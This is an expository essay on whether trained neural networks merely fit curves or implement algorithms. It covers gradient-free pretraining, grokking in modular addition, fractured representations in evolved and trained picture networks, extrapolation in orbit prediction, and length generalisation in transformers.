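The random-walk measurements support the same conclusion but don't determine the intrinsic dimension. Hoy and colleagues estimate that about 96 per cent of the directions in their 4-billion-weight model behave as if flat. The remaining 4 per cent would be 160 million directions, so the fit between prediction and measurement is compatible with a wide range of intrinsic dimensions.

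Low dimension also explains why the choice of method matters less in post-training. If only a few directions in weight space affect the score, even a crude method can find a good direction. This doesn't help when training starts from random weights, because the network still has to learn its features.

### Pretraining without gradients

In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch with evolution strategies. They tried populations of 2 to 1,048,576 copies of the model and concluded that pretraining needs large populations. A population of 30 was enough to fine-tune a model with billions of weights.

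Running a million copies would normally be too slow, since each copy needs its own random number for every weight. Sarkar and colleagues built the noise for each layer by multiplying a random column of numbers by a random row. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this takes 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The copies can then share most of the computation, which made training large models about a hundred times faster. Although the noise in each copy has a very simple structure, the sum over many copies is more complex.

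Sarkar and colleagues used evolution to train a model that read text one character at a time. Its weights were all 8-bit whole numbers, which are awkward for gradient descent for the same reason binary weights are. The model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, a measure of how badly it predicts each character. Guessing evenly among all 256 possible bytes would give 8 bits, and large language models trained with gradients typically get below 1. A comparison model trained by SGD reached 3.58, but it was a different kind of network, so the result doesn't show that evolution trains better.

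They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the update from evolution strategies approaches the true gradient as the number of weights d grows. The noise added to each weight must shrink faster than 1/√d, or the total length of the random change won't shrink. This fits the nearly identical training runs that Zhang and colleagues got with small noise.

A larger network needs more tries for an equally good estimate, and each try takes more computation. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) point out in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* that the computation per step therefore grows with the square of the number of weights, so a network with ten times as many weights needs a hundred times as much computation per step.

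Splitting the model into separate networks, each trained on its own portion of the text, reduces the noise in the estimate of each change's effect. When two networks share one score, random changes in one obscure the effect of changes in the other. Scoring each network separately removes this interference. Splitting a model into four parts should cut the noise to a quarter, and the measured reduction was a factor of 4.02.

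With 8.44 million weights and about 150 hours of processor time, a model split into two parts reached about 2.5 bits per byte, against 2.9 to 3.0 for a single network. Splitting it into eight parts lowered this only to about 2.47, and 256 parts reached 2.42 with 60 times as much computation. The parts also can't learn features from each other's text, and the method still used some gradients, since the output layer learned from exact derivatives.

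The attempts that Chaubard and colleagues list include work by Allaire and colleagues on pretraining GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights. GPT-2 Small is a quarter the size of the smallest model that Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned with 30 copies.

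## Do trained networks contain algorithms?

The features a network builds in training might store a vast number of training cases and interpolate smoothly between them, as "curve fitting" suggests. Or they might carry out the steps of a procedure that also works on cases that were not in the training data. Researchers have found examples of both inside trained networks.

### Furman's hypothesis

In January 2026 Zach Furman argued that networks learn procedures. On this view, deep learning is a tractable form of program synthesis, and it succeeds because training finds simple programs that explain the data. Furman doesn't claim to have invented the idea, and says many researchers at the leading AI companies hold some version of it.

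Furman uses "program" to mean a solution that combines simple pieces, each with only a few inputs. A logic gate in a chip, for example, takes two or three bits and returns one. A piece that took in the whole problem at once would just be a lookup table. Furman's claim is about the weights, since every network is a program in the trivial sense that a computer runs it layer by layer. Furman compares the network's design to a chip that leaves the factory as a blank grid of logic components, and training to the step in which an engineer configures that grid as a particular circuit.

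The ideal behind the hypothesis is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method from the 1960s that considers every program consistent with the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can run it exactly, and even approximations take exponential time. Furman suggests that gradient descent finds similar programs by a completely different method.

People who regard networks as curve fitters can cite the universal approximation theorem, which states that a network with one hidden layer can come as close as we like to any continuous function on a bounded region, given enough neurons. But the number of neurons needed can be impractically large. If we tabulate a function at ten values of each input, the table has 100 entries for two inputs and ten billion for ten inputs, and a photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about a million inputs. No continuous method of approximation can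 avoid this kind of growth for arbitrary smooth functions, so the theorem can't explain why networks of practical size work.

Functions with short programs take much less space to represent. To tell whether a list of 100 bits contains an odd number of 1s, a table needs 2<sup>100</sup> rows. A program can instead pair up the bits as in a knockout tournament, replace each pair with its XOR, and repeat until one bit is left. That takes 99 XOR steps in seven rounds. A network needs only two hidden values for each XOR, so about 200 hidden values in seven layers are enough. A network of reasonable size can therefore contain this circuit, though gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find it.

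Furman infers that real tasks must have a structure of this kind, since moderately sized networks can learn them. The inference is plausible, but as Furman acknowledges, tasks could be easier than arbitrary functions for some other reason. For example, a function that depends on only a few directions in its input space is much easier to learn than an arbitrary one.

### Two gaps and a dispute about a word

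Furman also admits that the hypothesis has two large gaps. One is that nobody has defined what a program is inside a network. Programs are discrete, so changing a single "less than" to "greater than" gives a different program, whereas weights vary continuously. We also can't identify a program with the function it computes, because a lookup table and a method of adding can give the same answers on every input.

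Dividing parameter space into regions with one program each doesn't help. Suppose a network contains a table and a method that always agree, and outputs a weighted average of their answers. We can slide the weighting from all table to all method without changing any answer, and there is no obvious point along the way at which to say the program changed. Furman's best clue is that some weights have no effect. For example, a network with a neuron that never activates behaves like a smaller network. Smooth changes in the weights can therefore add or remove working parts.

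The other gap is how small local steps could find short programs, since the loss doesn't measure program length. Furman conjectures that programs that share parts lie close together in parameter space, with simple ones on the way to complex ones. Learning in stages, with plateaus and sudden drops in the loss, would fit this conjecture, although the proofs about those stages concern neurons and directions, not programs.

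Readers also disputed the name "program synthesis". One commenter, who had done a doctorate in a program-synthesis laboratory, first took the argument to be that programs are fancy curves, which people who evolve programs already take for granted. In that field, the term means practical techniques for generating programs from specifications or examples, and trying every program in turn counts as one. The commenter suggested "program induction" instead. Furman replied that the argument was the reverse, that a process which looks like generic function fitting behaves like a search that favours simple programs. Polynomial regression doesn't do this, because someone chose its narrow set of formulas in advance. Furman kept "synthesis" partly because gradient descent seems to construct programs rather than enumerate them.

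Once the terms were clear, the commenter found the thesis close to obvious, but expected something more modest. The commenter expected networks to be about as modular as living things or evolved programs, with many clean parts but also "crazy coupling and fragility", and their solutions to be fairly simple but not the simplest. We can test this by looking inside networks, whatever we call the training process.

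### Addition on a circle

The clearest example of an algorithm in a trained network comes from addition modulo 113, where we add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. There are 113² = 12,769 possible pairs. Experimenters train a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on about 30 per cent of the pairs and keep the rest for testing.

The network soon gets all the training pairs right but does no better than chance on unseen pairs, so it has only memorised the training pairs. If training continues long enough, accuracy on the unseen pairs jumps to nearly 100 per cent. Power and colleagues discovered this delayed generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out what such a network computes after the jump.

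It places each number on a circle. With a modulus of 7 instead of 113, the number 3 sits 3/7 of the way round and 5 sits 5/7 of the way round. Adding the angles gives 8/7 of a turn, which ends in the same place as 1/7 of a turn, and 3 + 5 is indeed 1 modulo 7. The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, so it combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

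sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The cosines for 3 and 5 are −0.90 and −0.22, and the sines are 0.43 and −0.97. The identities give a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of 0.78, which is the position of the number 1.

The network then scores every possible answer c to the sum a + b. The score adds up several terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P)

where P is the modulus and k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers wind round the circle. For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or P, so every cosine equals 1. These are the scores for 3 + 5 modulo 7:

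| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the answers 0 and 2 score 0.62, not far below the right answer. With a modulus of 113, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, and a little noise could give one of them the highest score. Using several values of k solves this problem, because a wrong answer that scores well on one circle scores badly on another. The trained network uses a few values of k, which is enough.

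The whole algorithm is in the weights. The circle appears in the part of the network that encodes the numbers, the products appear in later layers, and experimenters can check each part by removing it. No step involves trying out alternatives, so a network can contain an algorithm without doing its own search.

### Why the network stops memorising

The memorised answers already gave a loss close to zero, and the data never changed, so something else must have favoured the trigonometric method. The usual explanation is weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the two-weight network uvx, for example, u = 100 and v = 0.02 give the same function as u = v = √2, but the squares of the weights add up to about 10,000 in the first case and 4 in the second, so weight decay favours the second. In the transformer, storing thousands of separate answers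 takes larger weights than the trigonometric method does. Once the loss is nearly flat, weight decay has time to move the network towards the trigonometric method.

Weight decay speeds up grokking but isn't essential to it. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on division modulo 97, with eight runs for each set-up. All eight runs without weight decay still generalised, but the median run took 1,255,000 steps, compared with 98,000 with weight decay. Some other bias in training must therefore also favour the general method, though more weakly.

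The jump in accuracy also follows slow progress inside the network. Nanda and colleagues found that the regular structure builds up gradually. Sheppard and colleagues saw the same in a network that fitted its training data within 1,000 steps but generalised only after about 79,000. Faint versions of the final patterns were visible long before the accuracy rose.

Grokking supports Furman's claim about what training produces, but it doesn't look like a search with a goal test. A search for any network that fits the training data would have stopped within the first 1,000 steps and returned one that had memorised the examples. The general method appeared only because training continued after the network fitted the data.

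Networks trained on less artificial tasks contain similar structure. In InceptionV1, which classifies photographs, Olah and colleagues (2020) traced a neuron that detects cars back to neurons that detect wheels, windows and car bodies, which combine the outputs of simpler shape detectors. The same edge detectors also help detect faces and buildings. A network that stored a separate template for each of its thousand categories would not share parts this way.

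Furman grants that clean and complete results like these are rare, and that the same methods usually explain only a small part of a language model. The defence is that these methods may be applied at the wrong level. Jonas and Kording showed in 2017 that standard neuroscience techniques fail to explain a chip that is certainly running programs, in this case arcade games. This is a fair reply to the claim that messy networks can't contain programs. But it also means that messiness is hardly evidence against the hypothesis, which makes the hypothesis harder to test.

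### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Language models also learn ordinary arithmetic, but they often get sums right through a collection of partial rules, according to Nikankin and colleagues (2024), whose work is cited in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025). One rule might apply only when a number falls within a certain range. A 2025 analysis of Anthropic's model Claude similarly found that it added 36 and 59 partly through a rough rule that a number near 40 plus a number near 50 comes to about 92.

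Rough rules can combine to give an exact answer. Suppose a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. One rule gives a total within five of 92, and another gives a last digit of 5. Only 95 satisfies both, and it is the correct total.

Such a collection is still a program by Furman's broad definition, because it combines simple pieces that each take few inputs. But the heuristics count against the stronger claim that training finds the simplest program for the task. A single method for adding would be shorter than dozens of rules for different ranges, and it would also work outside those ranges.

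Kumar and colleagues give a similar example from the board game Othello. A network trained only on lists of legal moves learned to keep track of the board, but it used many narrow rules where a person would learn one rule for the whole board. For example, one of the network's rules was that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent.

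The separate rules sometimes show in a model's answers. Asked to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, GPT-3 answered 9 in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake. A single method of counting may have replaced the separate rules, or the separate rules may now cover more cases. Kumar and colleagues point out that we can't tell which from correct answers.

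### Two networks that draw the same skull

To compare networks that give the same outputs but work differently inside, Kumar and colleagues used Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network draws each picture by taking each pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre and returning the pixel's colour. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, and a visitor picked one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then made random changes to the parents' networks, sometimes adding neurons or connections, to produce the next 15. The site set no target. Visitors published pictures they liked, others continued breeding from those, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

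Kumar and colleagues converted the skull's network into an equivalent one with ordinary layers. They then trained a network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull. Each of the picture's 65,536 pixels (256 × 256) was a training example. They call the method SGD, although each of the 100,000 steps used every pixel. The trained network's skull looks identical to the original.

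The only input is a position, so we can also draw each hidden neuron's output as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the pictures are an irregular patchwork, and the symmetry appears only in the final output.

Changing one weight at a time makes the contrast clearer. In the evolved network, varying one weight opens and closes the mouth and varying another makes an eye wink, while the picture remains a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture in meaningless ways and almost always breaks the symmetry. Kumar and colleagues selected the examples they printed, but they also published the results for every weight.

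They call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that several disconnected mechanisms handle one concept, and "entangled" means that things that should be independent affect each other. The evolved skull network is close to the opposite, a unified factored representation, in which each concept has one mechanism and there is little interference.

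A smaller example shows how a fracture can be undetectable from the outputs until a weight changes. Suppose the points x = −1 and x = 1 should both have brightness 4. The formula wx² with w = 4 gets both right, and raising w to 5 brightens both. A formula with a separate weight for each side of zero also gets both right, but raising one weight brightens only one side.

Kumar and colleagues checked two simpler explanations. One was that the tangling came from the skull network's unusual mix of neuron types, such as sine waves and bell curves, but networks with only a standard type of neuron were just as tangled. The other was that the trained network is orderly in some other coordinate system, since individual neurons are only one way to describe a layer. When they tested this by changing all the weights at once in random directions, the evolved skull still varied in meaningful ways, while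 the trained one still lost its structure.

They explain this by the order in which features were discovered. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before any image looked like a skull, and everything after that built on it. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture, so nothing in its training favored finding the symmetry first.

Evolution may not be what made the Picbreeder networks tidy. Woolley and Stanley (2011) ran the same kind of evolutionary algorithm with Picbreeder images as fixed targets, and the resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. The extra size suggests fracture but doesn't establish it. If these networks are fractured, then search with a fixed goal also produces tangled networks, and the two skulls differ because only one was made with a fixed goal, rather than because one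 came from search and the other from function fitting.

### How far the skull can take us

The skull is a toy problem. Each network draws a single picture and trains on every pixel, so the experiment doesn't test generalisation to new inputs. The three pictures that Kumar and colleagues studied in depth, a skull, a butterfly and an apple, all came from evolved networks. A tidy solution was therefore certain to exist, which may not be true of natural tasks. Language models also differ from these networks in design and train on far more varied data. Kumar and colleagues accept that many examples of a concept might unify a representation that a single picture leaves fractured, but they worry that examples will always be scarce at the frontier of knowledge.

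It also matters who chose the pictures. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Picbreeder with AI models in place of the human visitors. The models tended to publish dozens of near-copies of the same few forms, and the human collection scored higher on most measures of quality and variety.

The AI models did breed a skull, though a rougher one. When Earle and colleagues varied the weights of its network one at a time, the picture changed fairly smoothly and mostly still looked like a skull, but they found no weight that cleanly opened the mouth or closed an eye. This suggests that breeding without a target produces some order even without human taste, and that human taste may add more. The comparison is imprecise because the gradient-trained network draws a different skull and its wiring couldn't grow during training.

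Gradient descent can do better than it did on the original skull. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others in the same layer and retrained the rest, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343. The remaining neurons were visibly more symmetrical. To measure the effect, they changed each weight slightly and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed the same object. In their best trained networks, 18 to 28 per cent of the weights passed this test, depending on the picture, compared with 57 to 86 per cent in the evolved networks.

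Standard ways of removing the same number of weights gave a score of zero, so the choice of connections to keep mattered more than their number. Each picture also had its own best number of layers, and the score fell quickly with more or fewer. The test is crude because a weight that hardly does anything also passes. Still, the results suggest that gradient descent can find tidy solutions only for certain network designs.

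Sheppard and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the skull study, changed the loss instead of the design. They trained a second network to compress each neuron's pattern into two numbers and reconstruct it, then added the reconstruction error to the main network's loss. Irregular patterns are hard to compress, so the main network could lower its loss by making its neurons more regular. On the butterfly, this produced neurons with much clearer symmetry, though not from every random start. It also made the butterfly's small body slightly less accurate.

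Sheppard and colleagues then tried the method on division modulo 97, where they could measure generalisation, which they couldn't do with a single picture. Their fastest version compressed patterns of attention instead of neurons. It cut the median time to generalise from 98,000 steps to 8,000 with weight decay, and from 1,255,000 to 11,000 without. The method isn't reliable yet. Without weight decay, two of the eight runs failed to generalise within the limit, and a version that compressed neurons failed in seven. Each step also takes more computation because there are two networks to train. But a pressure towards regular patterns did help networks find a general method sooner.

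Large networks may also be less tangled than the skull suggests. In October 2026, the interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata argued that networks are easier to understand than most of the field had assumed, because individual neurons mostly have one job. If he is right, the case that large networks are entangled is weaker, but they could still be fractured. If one neuron counted only pencils and another counted only chickens, each would have a single job, but the network would still have split counting in two. Sheppard and colleagues likewise distinguish describing a representation from judging whether it is a good one. To find a fracture, researchers would have to check whether the same neurons count both pencils and chickens.

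## How does fitted behaviour extend beyond the training data?

Two networks that count equally well on familiar questions can give different answers on unfamiliar ones if one uses a single general method and the other uses dozens of narrow rules. On unfamiliar questions, a fitted curve's answers should depend on the form of its formula, while the rule that generated the data should still be right.

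### A parabola that straightens out

Suppose we train a network on points from y = x², with x between −3 and 3. It has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which turn negative values into zero. Each neuron's output is flat on one side of some point and sloped on the other, so each neuron adds one bend to the network's curve, which is straight between bends. Say the bends end up at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the curve is exactly right at every whole number from −3 to 3. Beyond the last bend, the curve rises by 5 whenever x rises by 1.

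| x | Correct value | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 25 | 19 |
| 10 | 100 | 44 |

More neurons make the curve smoother inside the training range but hardly help outside it. With thousands of bends, the slope at the edge would be close to 6, and the network would still give only 51 at x = 10. A neuron that switches on only above x = 5 outputs zero for every training example, so its derivatives are all zero and training never changes it.

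*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the predictions of two-layer ReLU networks in the kernel regime quickly become linear along any direction away from the origin. In its experiments, the predictions became linear almost as soon as the inputs left the training range. The same networks extrapolated well when the correct function was linear.

Suppose a program tries formulas in order of length, such as x, x + 1, x + x and x·x, and stops at the first one that fits every point. It returns x·x, which gives 100 at x = 10. It succeeds because its language includes multiplication, which makes the right answer short. A network whose neurons squared their inputs could also learn x² by gradient descent and extrapolate correctly. If the true curve stopped being a parabola at x = 4, both methods would be wrong, because nothing in the data would reveal the change.

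### What counts as near?

In the strict sense, a network interpolates when a new input is a weighted average of training inputs, with no negative weights. With one input variable, this means the new input lies between the smallest and largest training inputs. With many input variables, almost no new inputs meet the definition.

Suppose a million training inputs and one new input each consist of 100 independent numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The squares of the new input's numbers add up to about 100, so it is about 10 units from the centre. The distance each training input extends in the direction of the new one follows the same bell curve, and the largest of a million such distances is only about 5. An average can't exceed the largest value, so the new input isn't an average of the training inputs. We would need about 10<sup>23</sup> training inputs before one extended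 as far as 10.

Real inputs are more regular than this, since neighbouring pixels tend to match, but the same problem arises whenever inputs vary independently in many directions. A network can therefore extrapolate, by the strict definition, on nearly every test input and still do well. Hoeffding's inequality depends on inputs sharing a source, not on the distance between them, and a shared source is a more useful meaning of "near".

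*Constrained Diffusion for Data-Scarce Orbital Monte Carlo in Constellation Tasking* (2026) shows that networks that generate satellite trajectories can match new trajectories closely within the range of conditions they were trained on but poorly outside it, even with more training data. When the training set grew from 64 to 512 trajectories, the mismatch within that range fell from 0.085 to 0.017, where 0 is a perfect match. Outside the range, it fell only from 0.78 to 0.73.

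### Good orbits, wrong forces

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law.

A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position of a planet from ten million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 bins so that positions became tokens. The transformer's predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation. A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays still.

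Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub>/r², where m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on the true forces at 1 per cent of the positions in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and applied symbolic regression to its answers, searching through formulas built from addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals. They got a different law from each of five samples of solar systems, and all five laws were nonsense, including one in which the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m<sub>1</sub>)).

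For comparison, a second model received the true masses, velocities and relative positions. It was a simple curve fitter that predicted each force from the two most similar cases it had stored. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples. So fitting didn't prevent the search from finding the law when the model received the right quantities. The transformer had evidently not learned to represent those quantities in a form it could reuse.

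The transformer may have failed because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit in these simulations, so the mass can't be inferred from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a transformer on ten million pairs of bodies with comparable masses, which visibly affect each other's paths. The search again returned a wrong law, with the force proportional to m<sub>1</sub>/e<sup>r</sup>.

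Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. A network trained to predict moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. The network had learned enough about the board to choose a legal move, and what it had learned was also useful for another task. When they fine-tuned a transformer to identify which colour had more tiles, it reached 95.6 per cent accuracy with earlier training on moves and 75.4 per cent without it.

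An agent can also succeed at a task while poorly predicting the effects of its actions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied agents that use a network to make these predictions in simple simulated tasks, such as swinging a pole upright on a cart. Some agents that learned from images earned high rewards even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then removed the parts of one agent that had learned about rewards and actions, and made it plan using the predictions alone. Its reward dropped sharply on the tasks where the predictions were poor.

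### How a transformer can learn the force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) got an ordinary transformer to represent gravitational force by making three changes. One change was to replace binned positions with continuous coordinates. Each bin starts with its own random numbers, so the network initially treats neighbouring positions as unrelated, and in Vafa's trained network the bins still formed only a rough map of space. Another change was to add noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from its own small errors.

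The third change was to limit how many past positions the network received. Over a short time Δt, a planet moves according to

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last term adds the effect of gravity. A network given only two positions therefore has to compute the acceleration, while one given 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

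Liu and colleagues checked this with linear probes, which test whether a weighted sum of a network's internal values gives a particular quantity. A score of 1 is perfect. With two positions, the probes scored about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the shape of the ellipse. With 100 positions, they scored about 0.9 for the force and about 0.998 for the ellipse.

The network with 100 positions also predicted orbits better, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour a network that fits ellipses over one that computes forces. Liu and colleagues call the ellipse network a curve fitter, but an ellipse is also a rule that holds at any future time for one planet and one star. It fails when a third body matters or when the question is about something other than position.

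This reply to Vafa and colleagues covers an easier case. Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass, so two positions were enough to determine the next one. In the original data, the masses ranged from half to five times the sun's, and a network would need at least a third position to determine the star's pull. A probe also shows only that the force can be read from the network's internal values, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network would use it in a new task.

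Other designs build in more of the physics, which can reduce how much the network has to learn from data. In *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026), a network that derives forces from a learned energy function recovered the forces among three particles to within about 2 per cent on new trajectories from the same distribution. *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics* (2026) reports that the energy of simulated orbits drifted about an eighth as much with a similarly constrained network as with a comparison model.

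### From short inputs to long ones

Length provides a cleaner test than orbits, because the rule stays the same while the inputs grow. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers on inputs of length 8 to 32 and tested them on lengths up to 256. For each task they tried three sizes of network, nine ways of encoding positions and five random starts, and counted a success if any one network did well at every length. Six of the 16 tasks carried over. These are some of the results:

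| Task | Carried over? |
|---|---|
| Are there more 1s than 0s? | Yes |
| Is the number of 1s odd, counting only a few fixed positions? | Yes |
| What followed this symbol earlier in the input? | Yes |
| The same kind of lookup, two or three times in a row | No |
| Is the number of 1s odd, counting the whole input? | No |
| Add two binary numbers | No |
| Is there a route between two points in a network? | No |

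A transformer can compare the numbers of 1s and 0s by averaging over the input and checking whether the average is above one half, which works at any length. Counting only a few fixed positions also works on longer inputs because the extra symbols can be ignored. With parity over the whole input, however, every additional 1 reverses the answer. As the number of 1s goes from 0 to 256, the answer changes 256 times, and training on inputs of up to 32 symbols covers only the first 32 changes. But the networks in these experiments couldn't fit parity even at the training lengths, so their failure didn't come from extrapolation.

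Different tasks needed different ways of encoding positions. None of the seven theories that Altabaa and colleagues compared predicted all 16 results. The most successful, based on simple counting programs in a language called C-RASP, predicted 13.

For addition, the length of the examples can matter more than their number. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, cite a 2021 experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which models with up to 3 billion weights trained on 15-digit numbers couldn't add 20-digit ones. Training on 30-digit numbers carried over to 60-digit ones, but beyond a certain amount, extra data made little difference. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) notes that standard transformers still struggle to extend binary addition to longer numbers without explicit hints about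 each digit's position.

### One rule or a separate solution for every length?

Recurrent networks read an input one item at a time and apply the same update at each step. A transformer can combine all the items at once, so it need not use the same method for 10 items as for 20. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues measured the consequences in over 200,000 training runs in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026).

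In one task, networks had to report after each bit of the input whether the number of 1s so far was odd. With inputs of up to 5 bits, a transformer needed 27 training examples and a recurrent network called an LSTM needed 4. With inputs of up to 30 bits, the transformer needed about 11,700 and the LSTM needed 2. Two long examples were enough for the LSTM because every step in them illustrated the same update.

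Ebrahimi and colleagues also compared the number of examples a network needed to learn all input lengths together with the total needed by separate networks that each learned one length. If a network reuses one method, learning the lengths together should take fewer examples. For addition modulo 5 with written intermediate steps, the transformer needed about 3.6 times as many examples as the separate networks combined, so different lengths interfered with each other. Recurrent networks needed fewer examples to learn the lengths together in the formats that suited them. In those cases, they also handled longer inputs than they had trained on.

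Language models can partly avoid the problem by dividing their work. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a network solves Sudoku puzzles in segments and summarises its progress after each one. Each segment is about as long as those in training, even when the whole solution is many times longer.

### Would a perfect search know when to stop?

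Yang and colleagues studied an ideal learner that lists every C-RASP program up to a given size and checks each against the correct answers for all strings up to some length. They proved that no algorithm can calculate a length that is always sufficient, even for programs equivalent to two-layer transformers.

The proof uses the fact that these programs can encode equations relating the counts of different letters in a string. Consider a program that accepts a string only if it contains at least one b and the numbers of a's and b's satisfy a² = 61b² + 1. The smallest solution is a = 1,766,319,049 and b = 226,153,980. On every string of fewer than 1,992,473,029 letters, this program gives the same answers as one that rejects everything. No algorithm can decide in general whether such equations have solutions, so no algorithm can tell how long the learner has to keep checking.

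If the numbers inside the transformer have fixed precision, as they do on real computers, it is possible to calculate a sufficient input length, but that length may be exponential in the size of the program. These are worst cases, and short inputs are enough to identify many useful rules. Even so, replacing gradient descent with a perfect search wouldn't guarantee correct answers on longer inputs.

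### Is the model the dataset?

In the post describing deep learning as curve fitting, Davis writes that "the model is the dataset". The immediate point is correct, since a loss function such as squared error implies nothing about a network until we specify which examples it applies to. But the slogan leaves out too much to explain how the network behaves on new inputs.

Changing the type of neuron can turn a straight continuation into a parabola, even with the same training points. An LSTM and a transformer trained on the same bits can differ in whether they learn a reusable update. Peleg and Hein found that the scale of SGD's starting weights also affects how a network behaves beyond its training data. One reply to *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* argues that a low loss constrains a network only on the kind of data it trained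 on, and that elsewhere we depend on its inductive bias.

In *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak contrasts two pictures of learning. In the first, a statistician fits a model by minimising a loss. The result depends strongly on the choice of loss and data, and extra data eventually brings only small refinements. In the second, a student learns a mathematical skill from exercises. Varied practice helps, abilities can appear suddenly, and students who use different textbooks can end up with much the same understanding.

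Barak grants that the mathematics and code of deep learning match the first picture, but argues that the second better describes how large networks behave, especially when they learn general features from unlabelled data. In one experiment, Barak and colleagues joined the early layers of a network trained without labels to the later layers of one trained with labels, and the combined network worked nearly as well as the originals. This suggests that different training goals can produce similar internal features, which a strict reading of "the model is the dataset" wouldn't predict.

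Barak's claim that performance is largely independent of the loss and the data applies only to reasonable choices of each, and the orbit experiment shows how much that condition matters. Vafa's transformer trained on ten million solar systems, but always on the same kind of task, and its skill at predicting positions didn't transfer to predicting forces. Large language models train on far more varied material, which may be why the comparison to a student suits them better.

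## What can search solve that gradient descent cannot learn, and the reverse?

Small transformers couldn't learn to tell whether a whole input contained an odd number of 1s, even at the lengths they trained on. Theorists use a harder version of this task, the parity problem, to compare gradient descent with other methods. Someone secretly picks a subset of the bits. An input's label is 1 if the chosen bits contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. A learner sees random inputs with their labels and has to work out the subset to label new inputs.

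A set of 50 bits has 19,600 subsets of three bits, about 10 billion subsets of ten, and 2<sup>50</sup> (about 1.1 quadrillion) subsets in total.

### Finding the subset with algebra

Suppose there are three bits, and the examples are 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1, and 111 with label 0. Let s<sub>i</sub> be 1 if bit i is in the subset and 0 otherwise. The examples then mean that s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub> is odd, s<sub>2</sub> + s<sub>3</sub> is odd, and s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub> + s<sub>3</sub> is even. The first and last sums differ only by s<sub>3</sub>, so s<sub>3</sub> must be 1. Then s<sub>2</sub> is 0 and s<sub>1</sub> is 1, so the subset is the first and third bits.

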